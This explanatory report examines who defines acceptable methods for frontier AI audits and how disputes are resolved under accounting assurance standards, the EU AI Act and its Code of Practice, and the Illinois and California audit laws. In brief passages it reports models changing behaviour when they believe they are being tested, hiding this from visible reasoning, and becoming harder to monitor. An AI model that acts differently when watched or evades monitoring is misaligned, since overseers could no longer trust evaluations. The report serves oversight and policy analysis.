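# Who sets acceptable methods for auditing frontier AI systems, and how disputes over them are settled

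## What a frontier AI audit examines and where disagreement can arise

In a frontier AI audit, outsiders examine the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditor's work as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", which distinguishes an audit from the testing that anyone with an account can do. The paper counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so the set of frontier systems changes as the technology improves.

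Demand for such audits rose quickly in 2026. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

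Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026, and no consensus on basic working arrangements. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to staff more than to documents, but that auditors who work in a company's offices make friends there and find it harder to criticise.

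### Models, systems and companies

An auditor can examine a model, a deployed system or a company. The model is the trained network alone. A deployed system also includes filters on inputs and outputs, standing instructions, tools such as web search, and limits on how much a customer may do. An auditor examining a company asks who may approve a release, how staff handle incidents, and how well the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware, because records of how computing power was used can reveal a training run or an internal system that the company never mentioned.

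A correct finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an audit may correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is tightly controlled, while the developer's own staff use a version with wider permissions or the servers that store the weights are exposed. The developer may also loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat the company as the main unit of analysis, though they admit that this is hard to achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried something close to this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own operations.

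An evaluation is narrower than an audit and measures something specific, such as how many hacking tasks a model completes or how often it lies under pressure. An auditor uses evaluations, documents and interviews to judge whether the facts support a claim or meet a standard, then reports the conclusion. For example, if a model scores 30% on a hacking evaluation, an auditor could check whether the developer followed its own written rule for releasing a model with that score. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes assurance as a layer above testing, in which an independent professional judges the evidence from testing and gives an opinion that others can rely on.

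### Five roles

Accountants had terms for the parties to an audit long before anyone audited AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international rules for the accounting profession. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results and distinguishes five roles. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined. The measurer, or evaluator, measures it against criteria. The engaging party hires the practitioner. The practitioner, commonly called the auditor, gathers evidence and states a conclusion. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report.

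One organisation can hold several roles. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low chance of a catastrophe resulting from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of unpublished material from Anthropic. Anthropic was the responsible party because it built the model, and the measurer because it assessed the risk. It also comes closest to being the engaging party. METR was the practitioner, and the intended users were presumably the officials, customers and members of the public who wanted to know whether to believe the report. The roles help to identify who did what, although they fit loosely because METR is a research group and the IAASB wrote its rules for firms under accountants' ethics and quality-control codes.

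Accountants call it an attestation engagement when the developer does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. METR would have carried out a direct engagement if it had measured the risk itself and reported the answer. Both forms require at least three parties, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user. The responsible party and the intended users may still belong to the same organisation. For instance, a supervisory board can seek assurance about information that the executive board has provided. A confidential report that never leaves the developer can therefore count as assurance in the accountants' sense, provided that its intended users include someone other than the people responsible for what the auditor examined.

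The IAASB also has the practitioner determine the nature, timing and extent of the procedures, although intended users and the engaging party may help decide what the engagement covers. If the engaging party and the practitioner agree the procedures in advance, and the practitioner only reports the findings, accountants call the work an agreed-upon procedures engagement, and it produces no assurance conclusion.

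### How much confidence an audit can give

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their description of each level and their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

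| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can establish | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and staff interviews | No glaring problems in that system, with heavy reliance on the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence, favourable tests picked out from a larger set, gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
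| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources and a strong motive | Several million dollars a year |

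They recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-year with some investment, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The scale is a proposal and, judging by the evidence they present, no authority has adopted it. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

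The sample conclusions for the levels show how much the wording matters. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through the developer's interface produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion does not rule out abilities that only more skilful prompting would bring out, or systems the auditor did not know about. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it had reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

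A higher level of assurance does not make up for unsuitable criteria. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one, and vice versa. A developer could pay for several years of auditing with full access and still be assessed against the wrong criteria.

### Four questions inside one dispute

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no serious help with cyberattacks, and an auditor tests the model and disagrees. They could disagree about which criterion applies, how to measure it, what the result shows, or what action should follow.

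The developer and the auditor may disagree first about the criterion, "serious help." A developer who says the model gives no serious help may mean that it cannot break into a well-defended network unaided. The auditor may be thinking of a novice who can use the model to do what used to take a specialist. They can then agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions. The IAASB gives the example of two people measuring customer satisfaction, one by complaints resolved and the other by repeat purchases, who reach different answers about the same customers. It requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Serious help" is not reliable, because two competent auditors would apply it differently. The developer's narrower reading is clearer, but it looks incomplete if the people who will rely on the audit worry mainly about novices. Further testing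 cannot resolve this disagreement, so someone has to choose a definition based on which harm the audit is meant to guard against.

A developer and an auditor can agree on a pass mark but disagree about how to run the test. Suppose they agree that a model passes if it can write working attack code for fewer than one in five previously unseen software flaws. The developer tests the public version of the model and allows one attempt at each flaw, while the auditor switches off the safety filters and allows ten. The number of attempts alone can change the result, even if the filters have no effect. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the model succeeds on about 5% of the flaws under the developer's procedure and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, under the auditor's. It therefore passes the developer's test and fails the auditor's, though neither side has made a mistake.

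The better procedure depends on what one assumes about the attacker. A patient criminal will try again, which favours ten attempts. It is harder to say whether that criminal could also get past the filters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards when the aim is to put an upper bound on the risk. They also want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating the ones the company picked. A developer can fairly reply that the public never uses the unfiltered model, and that an upper bound is a poor guide to the likely harm.

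Suppose the developer and auditor agree on that too, and the model succeeds on four of the 30 flaws tested, or 13%. The developer declares a pass. But with so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 31%, so the model's true rate could be above or below the one-in-five threshold. The auditor can accept the score and still deny that it supports the developer's claim to have passed. Brown lists adequate sample size among the questions that accounting standards have not yet resolved for systems whose output varies from run to run.

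The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised a test. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models changed their behaviour according to whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed any sign of this in their visible reasoning. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not let anyone anticipate problems.

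An auditor can agree with a developer's conclusion but find the developer's evidence for it insufficient. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations.

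The developer and the auditor can also disagree about how to act on the findings. They may agree that the model helps novices write attack code but differ over whether to postpone the release, restrict the model to vetted customers, or release it and watch for abuse. Test results alone can't settle that choice, because it also depends on the model's benefits and on how much risk is tolerable. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner alone is responsible for the conclusion, but the role carries no power to stop a release. In practice, the decision each party wants can also influence its view of the test procedure. A company that fears a delay has a reason to attack the procedure, because a technical objection sounds more respectable than a commercial one, while an auditor who wants a delay may be tempted to defend it.

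### How a method gains force

An audit method can become binding through a statute, a regulator's rule, official recognition of a standard, a contract, professional custom or a court judgment, but its quality alone does not make it binding.

A legislature can require an audit without specifying any test. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, lists three US states that have begun to require audits. A regulator can fill in the detail by rule. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, and Brown reports that the European Commission modelled the audit rules on the assurance standard ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, auditors coped with questions about process but had almost no criteria for how the algorithms behaved, so each firm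 wrote its own from the text of the law. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits and lobbied for ISAE 3000, so Brown's praise for the standard deserves some scepticism. Brown's admission about the lack of criteria is more persuasive, and Brundage and colleagues also find no accepted set detailed enough for frontier AI.

Public authorities can also recognise a standard that a private body wrote, so that a company that follows it is presumed to have met the law. Accountants similarly presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable if they are relevant to what the users need to know, unless something suggests otherwise.

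Contracts and professional custom currently determine most of what counts as an acceptable audit, and the two can conflict. Several evaluation groups have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, under which evaluators often need at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on a shorter period, five business days, to examine the Astra model before its release. It narrowed the scope of its work and ended up with four days, NPR reported.

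A court may be the last to consider whether a developer's testing was adequate, after someone has been harmed. To decide whether the developer was negligent, a judge or jury must consider what a reasonable developer would have done, and evidence of what auditors customarily test can help. Brundage and colleagues regard the standard of care for deploying frontier AI as unsettled, so a company can choose a test in good faith and learn only from a later judgment whether it was enough.

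## What European Union law says about evaluation methods

The European Union's AI Act contains the main binding rules on testing frontier models in Europe. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate those models using state-of-the-art protocols, and assess and mitigate the risks they pose to the Union. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the procedure.

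"State of the art" sets a level that rises as practice improves, but it does not specify a test. A developer that allows a model one attempt at each software flaw and an auditor that allows ten could both claim to meet it. They also cannot find the answer in the scientific literature. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has described safety benchmarks for systemic risk as still in development.

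The provider interprets the phrase first, when it chooses its tests, and the Commission can then disagree. The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms, and it acts through the AI Office. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two cannot hold different legal positions. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions.

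### Five instruments, from strongest to weakest

Five kinds of document can add detail to the evaluation duty. The table ranks them by how hard it is for a provider to depart from each.

| Instrument | Who drafts it | Who approves it | What a provider gains by following it | What a provider must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules, Article 56(9) | The Commission | The Commission, after a vote by member states' representatives | Compliance with a binding rule | Article 56 offers no alternative |
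| Common specifications, Article 41 | The Commission, after consulting an advisory forum | The Commission, after the same vote | A presumption of compliance | Justify a solution that is at least equivalent |
| Harmonised standards, Article 40 | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission, which assesses the standard and publishes its reference | A presumption of compliance, as far as the standard covers the duty | Show compliance by other adequate means |
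| Code of Practice, Article 56 | Independent experts, with providers and others taking part | The Commission, which assesses whether the code is adequate | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Show compliance by other adequate means |
| Guidelines | The Commission | The Commission | Knowledge of how the Commission reads the Act | Nothing formal, but the Commission may disagree |

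The Commission may adopt common rules in two situations: if nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the code proves inadequate. Neither has arisen. The code received a positive assessment in 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The deadline seems to apply only to an unfinished code, so the Commission could probably still write the method itself if it later found the code inadequate. Providers therefore have a reason to take revisions of the code seriously, since they could otherwise face a binding rule.

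Common specifications are a fallback for when standardisation fails. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard. It can adopt common specifications only if no standards body accepted the request, the work missed its deadline, or the resulting standard did not meet the request or did not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no published standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period. If a standard is published later, the Commission must repeal the parts of its specification that cover the same subject.

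No harmonised standard under the AI Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal as of the first quarter of 2026, according to Asym Intel's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026). Lawmakers cited late standards when they postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not postpone the core duties on general-purpose models, so providers of those models have to meet the state of the art without a standard that defines it. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* put the wait for standards at three years or more.

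According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines issued so far explain who counts as a provider, what placing a model on the market means, and when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. They don't cover evaluation methods. The Commission can also set detailed methods for measuring some items in a model's technical documentation, and it can add benchmarks for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Neither power covers how a provider should test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

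### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) came into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments to Articles 41, 53 or 55. It does list a new paragraph in Article 40, which requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together. That paragraph covers only high-risk systems, so it does not speed up a standard for frontier models.

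The Omnibus made a more important change to Article 56. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The reason given in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the operative text, is that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, take the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board (where member states sit), and publish its assessment.

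A company can therefore follow the Code of Practice closely and still be found to have broken the Act. Such a finding would be awkward for the Commission, which has declared the Code adequate, but the text does not prevent it. Martino Lena, a critic of the regime, writes that signing the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but the Omnibus recital contradicts that.

After the amendments, Article 53(4), which governs the documentation duties of all general-purpose AI providers, still refers to an "approved" code, although the formal power to approve codes no longer exists. The recital uses the phrase "assessed as adequate" instead, and the Commission will probably read "approved" to mean the same thing. A provider can rely on a code under Article 53(4) only until a harmonised standard is published. A company that has built its testing programme around the Code may then have to rebuild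 it on a different basis.

### What the Code asks of a model evaluation

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter over nine months, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute site. They used working groups, and the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also promised workshops for model providers and member states. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite every provider to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Providers, which would have to follow the Code, thus had a recognised role in writing it.

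The chapter appeared in July 2025. It applies to models but not to the AI systems built on them, so the Code alone does not provide the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want. The chapter singles out four risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, a signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could come about, then analyse them using model evaluations and information that does not depend on the model.

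The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to accepting that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. A provider can therefore use a multiple-choice test instead of a long practical exercise only if the test conclusively rules out the risk. The test might do so if the model fails every basic question in virology, but not if the model answers most of them correctly, because that result leaves open whether it could help someone carry out the practical work.

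The Code is most specific about elicitation, a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's Appendix 3.2, which requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must reduce the chance that the tester underestimates the model or that the model deceives the tester. They must also match what a likely wrongdoer could do and how people will use the model. Elicitation methods include giving the model more computing time per question, connecting it to tools, training it further and improving the prompts.

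Those requirements would help settle the dispute over one attempt or ten in the auditor's favour if the scenario involves a persistent criminal. However, the Code does not specify a number of attempts. Ten might be too few for a well-funded criminal group, and the provider makes the initial estimate.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template for companies that want to follow the Code, shows how much else a signatory has to cover. It has headings for evaluation teams' qualifications and resources, the choice of suitable tests and the rigour with which staff run them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. That is fair, but the chapter mostly clarifies what a provider must consider and justify, and the Code seldom prescribes the answer.

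### Who may evaluate from outside

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exemptions. A provider can skip this evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules.

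In return, the provider must give them adequate access. Examples include access to the model's internal activations, the raw scores it uses to choose each word, its written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. This access is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

The second exemption, for providers that cannot find an assessor, could apply often because few organisations can do this work. While the Code was being drafted, the European think tank interface argued that a provider should have to search for four weeks before claiming that no assessor was available, and that the AI Office should accredit evaluators. The Code's "reasonable efforts" test is looser than a four-week search, and a provider close to a release date may find it easy to satisfy.

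The AI Office has since started to define what counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts with a record of high-quality evaluations or influential writing on the subject to an online workshop, and experts from 19 organisations attended on 15 July 2026. At the workshop, the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. Evaluators should know the field in question, such as biology or hacking, and have the skills to assess systemic risk. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

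The workshop dealt with evaluators hired by providers, which makes financial independence hard to require. Few of them could pass if any fee from a provider counted as influence. A score allows for degrees, so a firm that earns 5% of its income from one developer could rate higher than a firm that earns 80%. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal and suggested clarifications to the scoring system and to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office had chosen many of them for their experience as evaluators, so some were presumably commenting on rules for their own business.

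The Office says the report gives its current view, which may change as the field develops. Evaluators and providers can use it to predict how the Office will judge an evaluation, but it is not a settled rule. The report does not cover the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, because the call for participants excluded their qualifications from the workshop's scope.

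### How Meta can defend a different method

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta signed nothing. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

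General-purpose AI providers must keep documentation that includes their model's testing process and evaluation results, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Under Article 53(4), a provider outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Meta has often published its models for anyone to download, but the exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk.

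Under Article 53(4), the provider must show that its means of compliance are "adequate", and the Commission assesses them. The article does not list what evidence would be enough. The word "adequate" helps Meta, because Article 41 is stricter and requires a provider that rejects a common specification to have a solution "at least equivalent" to it. Outside the Code, Meta can argue that its means only have to satisfy the Act, even if they differ from the Code or demand less in some respect.

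If Meta assessed hacking risk with a large in-house team and new tests, but no outside evaluator, it would probably have to explain which attackers it had in mind, why its tests reflect current practice, and how it knows that the model could not do more than the tests showed. The Commission would probably compare the answers with the Code, which it has already judged adequate, so the Code may influence even companies that reject it.

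Meta's weakest point would be the lack of an outside evaluator. The AI Office describes external evaluators as a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and it links them to Article 55(1)(b) as well as to the Code. Meta could reply that the detailed requirement appears in the Code, a voluntary document that it declined to sign. This is a serious argument, but the Commission has an incentive to resist it because, if Meta succeeded, signatories would question why they were paying for outside tests.

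The Commission also promised companies that sign the Code a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that take another route, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign keeps more control over its methods, but it has to defend each one to an authority that has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

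### The scientific panel

The Commission has expert help in judging these technical arguments. The business news site Verdict reported in August 2026 that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The European Commission set up the panel to support enforcement and advise the AI Office, and chose its members through a public call. The call aimed for one to three members from each EU country, provided that suitable candidates applied and the panel covered the necessary fields. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term (European Commission, 2025). This rule protects the panel from commercial pressure, but it also excludes people who currently test models under contract to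 developers, and those people have some of the most recent experience.

The panel's clearest legal power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. The Commission may then decide to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings it under Article 55 even if its training fell below the computing threshold. If the panel thought a provider's test was out of date, its advice could strongly influence the AI Office but would not bind the provider.

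### Whose definitions does the AI Office enforce?

Providers make so many of the choices described above that some critics doubt whether the AI Office can supervise them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. He argues that the Code identifies the stages at which a provider must disclose something but lets the provider decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so judgments about values can pass as technical necessities.

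Martino Lena's best example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so testers could not tell from those attempts whether it was able to do them. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 20 tasks out of 100, fails 50 and refuses 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and about 29% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible and that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but objects that OpenAI did not present it as a choice between two kinds of error.

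The Code addresses Martino Lena's first example better than the criticism suggests. Its rules against underestimating a model weigh against treating refusals as failures and favour testing a version that refuses less. They help less with the second example. OpenAI released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better test procedures cannot establish how much loss of monitoring is acceptable. The third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The Code requires outside evaluators, but providers choose them.

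There are good reasons to leave much of this open. A rule that fixed today's best test could oblige companies to keep running it after it no longer suited newer models, and a standard takes years to write. A flexible code also lets providers use a better method as soon as one exists. Martino Lena largely agrees, and calls it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where providers must make value judgments. Providers would record what they decided at each point and why, and the Office could compare their records.

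Such a list would make disputes easier to start, because a critic could point to a specific decision. But the Office would still have to work out which decisions to reject, and the list would do little to prevent false or selective answers. Signatories of an open letter that Uuk describes, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, focus on this second weakness. They say that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

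Article 56 already requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code as standards emerge, so the Office could add Martino Lena's list at the next revision without new legislation. Checking what providers write in it would depend much more on the budget, because verification requires staff. According to Soares, the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

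**Note for the editor**

The brief asked for the wording of Article 55 to be quoted and analysed, but this section only paraphrases it. The researcher's tool blocked an Article 55 page with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere. I therefore left out the Article 55 text later taken from the Osborne Clarke redline and used the redline only for other articles. If you clear the wording for use, it belongs in the opening and in the Meta passage.

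## What United States law says about audit methods

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier AI audits are state laws, which leave most questions of method to the auditors. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley. California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. The table gives the few words in each law that govern method.

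| Law | What it requires | Words that govern method | Who interprets them first | What a public authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual audit of every large frontier developer, from 2028 | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | The auditor | The Attorney General can sue the developer for a penalty |
| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers; auditors may apply for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs) | The "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" that the applicant proposes | The applicant | The Government Operations Agency sets the criteria for designation and can suspend or end it |
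| California AB 1405 | Registration, from 2029, of anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | "widely recognized industry standards", where appropriate ones are available | The auditor | The same agency can adopt regulations and remove an auditor from the registry |

### Illinois: a duty to audit, with the standard left open

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor annually from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets these criteria if that is later. Some duties under the Act begin in 2027, although Cooley says the whole law takes effect in 2028.

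The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It also covers the reports that accompany new models. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could apparently leave them out. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests a broader scope by describing an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, and Cooley describes it similarly.

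Accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements. AI audits don't examine financial statements, so a court would presumably read the phrase more broadly, as whatever competent auditors generally follow. Such standards exist for the audit process, including ISAE 3000 and its American counterparts.

There is much less agreement on how to test a frontier model. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures. They opposed a bill on auditors, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, reached a similar conclusion.

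In Illinois, the developer's own framework will fill much of this gap. The developer defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and explains how it assesses them, and the auditor checks whether it did what it promised. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to measure hacking ability by giving the model one attempt at each software flaw. The auditor thinks ten attempts would be more realistic, but finds that staff ran the test as described. The auditor would still have to report that the developer complied on that point.

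The auditor could still argue that the developer misled the public by announcing a low risk on the strength of a weak test, since section 10 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so the two sides would then argue about whether one attempt was a reasonable method. Accounting rules may also help the auditor, because a framework that promised rigorous testing and nothing more specific would fail ISAE 3000's requirement of reliable criteria. If the Illinois phrase covers such rules, an auditor could report that the framework is too vague to audit.

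The Act also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so promising ten attempts carries more legal risk than promising one. Publicity partly offsets this incentive to promise less, because anyone can read the framework and the developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### Who could define the Illinois standard

The Act gives no state agency the power to define the audit standard. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives incident reports, sets the form of developers' disclosure statements and charges developers for the cost of running the scheme. From 2029 it must also produce an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act. It could use that report to ask the legislature to define the standard.

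The Attorney General has more influence, as the only official who can sue for penalties, and private citizens have no right to sue over violations of the Act. If the Attorney General thought an audit was too superficial, the state could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the Act requires, and a court would have to decide what auditors generally accept. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least as much as the maximum first penalty, so a developer might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having a good one.

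Published reports may eventually establish the accepted practice that the Act assumes exists. Each auditor must describe the methodology and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Auditors in 2029 will then be able to see what auditors did in 2028, except for what was redacted. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the details of a hacking test could fall under all four. The agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted version. The Act gives them no express right to the full report, although it exempts any full copy they hold from public-records requests.

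Access is another weak point. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but the Act does not mention access to models or staff. An auditor who wants to run new tests would have to argue that the model is one of the necessary materials. Interviews, which Chiodo values above documents, are harder to classify as materials. A developer may also require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

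### California: auditors propose their own methods

Under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, the auditor proposes the method and the state decides whether the auditor is expert enough. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO partly by its skill in identifying the metrics and methodologies behind a risk assessment. An applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it intends to use. The Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, must write the criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028.

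At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable methods, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. One applicant could propose ten attempts at each software flaw, and another could propose one. The agency could write criteria that exclude the weaker test, but the law does not require it to. It could also designate both organisations and let developers choose between them, and developers would have a reason to choose the easier test. The law prohibits payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but it does not stop a developer from choosing an assessor because of its method.

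The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups give input on "the identification of standards", and the agency reports their findings to the legislature.

An IVO may change its methods, but it must report each year on its standards and methods and on any changes to the information in its application. The agency must have procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, and these must take account of failures to follow "appropriate standards", misrepresentations in an application or audit report, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO that promised ten attempts but used only one, without disclosing it, would clearly risk its designation. If it used all ten and reached a conclusion the developer disliked, its designation should be safe unless the developer could persuade the agency that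 the method was poor enough to call the IVO's competence into question.

### The standards commission that lawmakers removed

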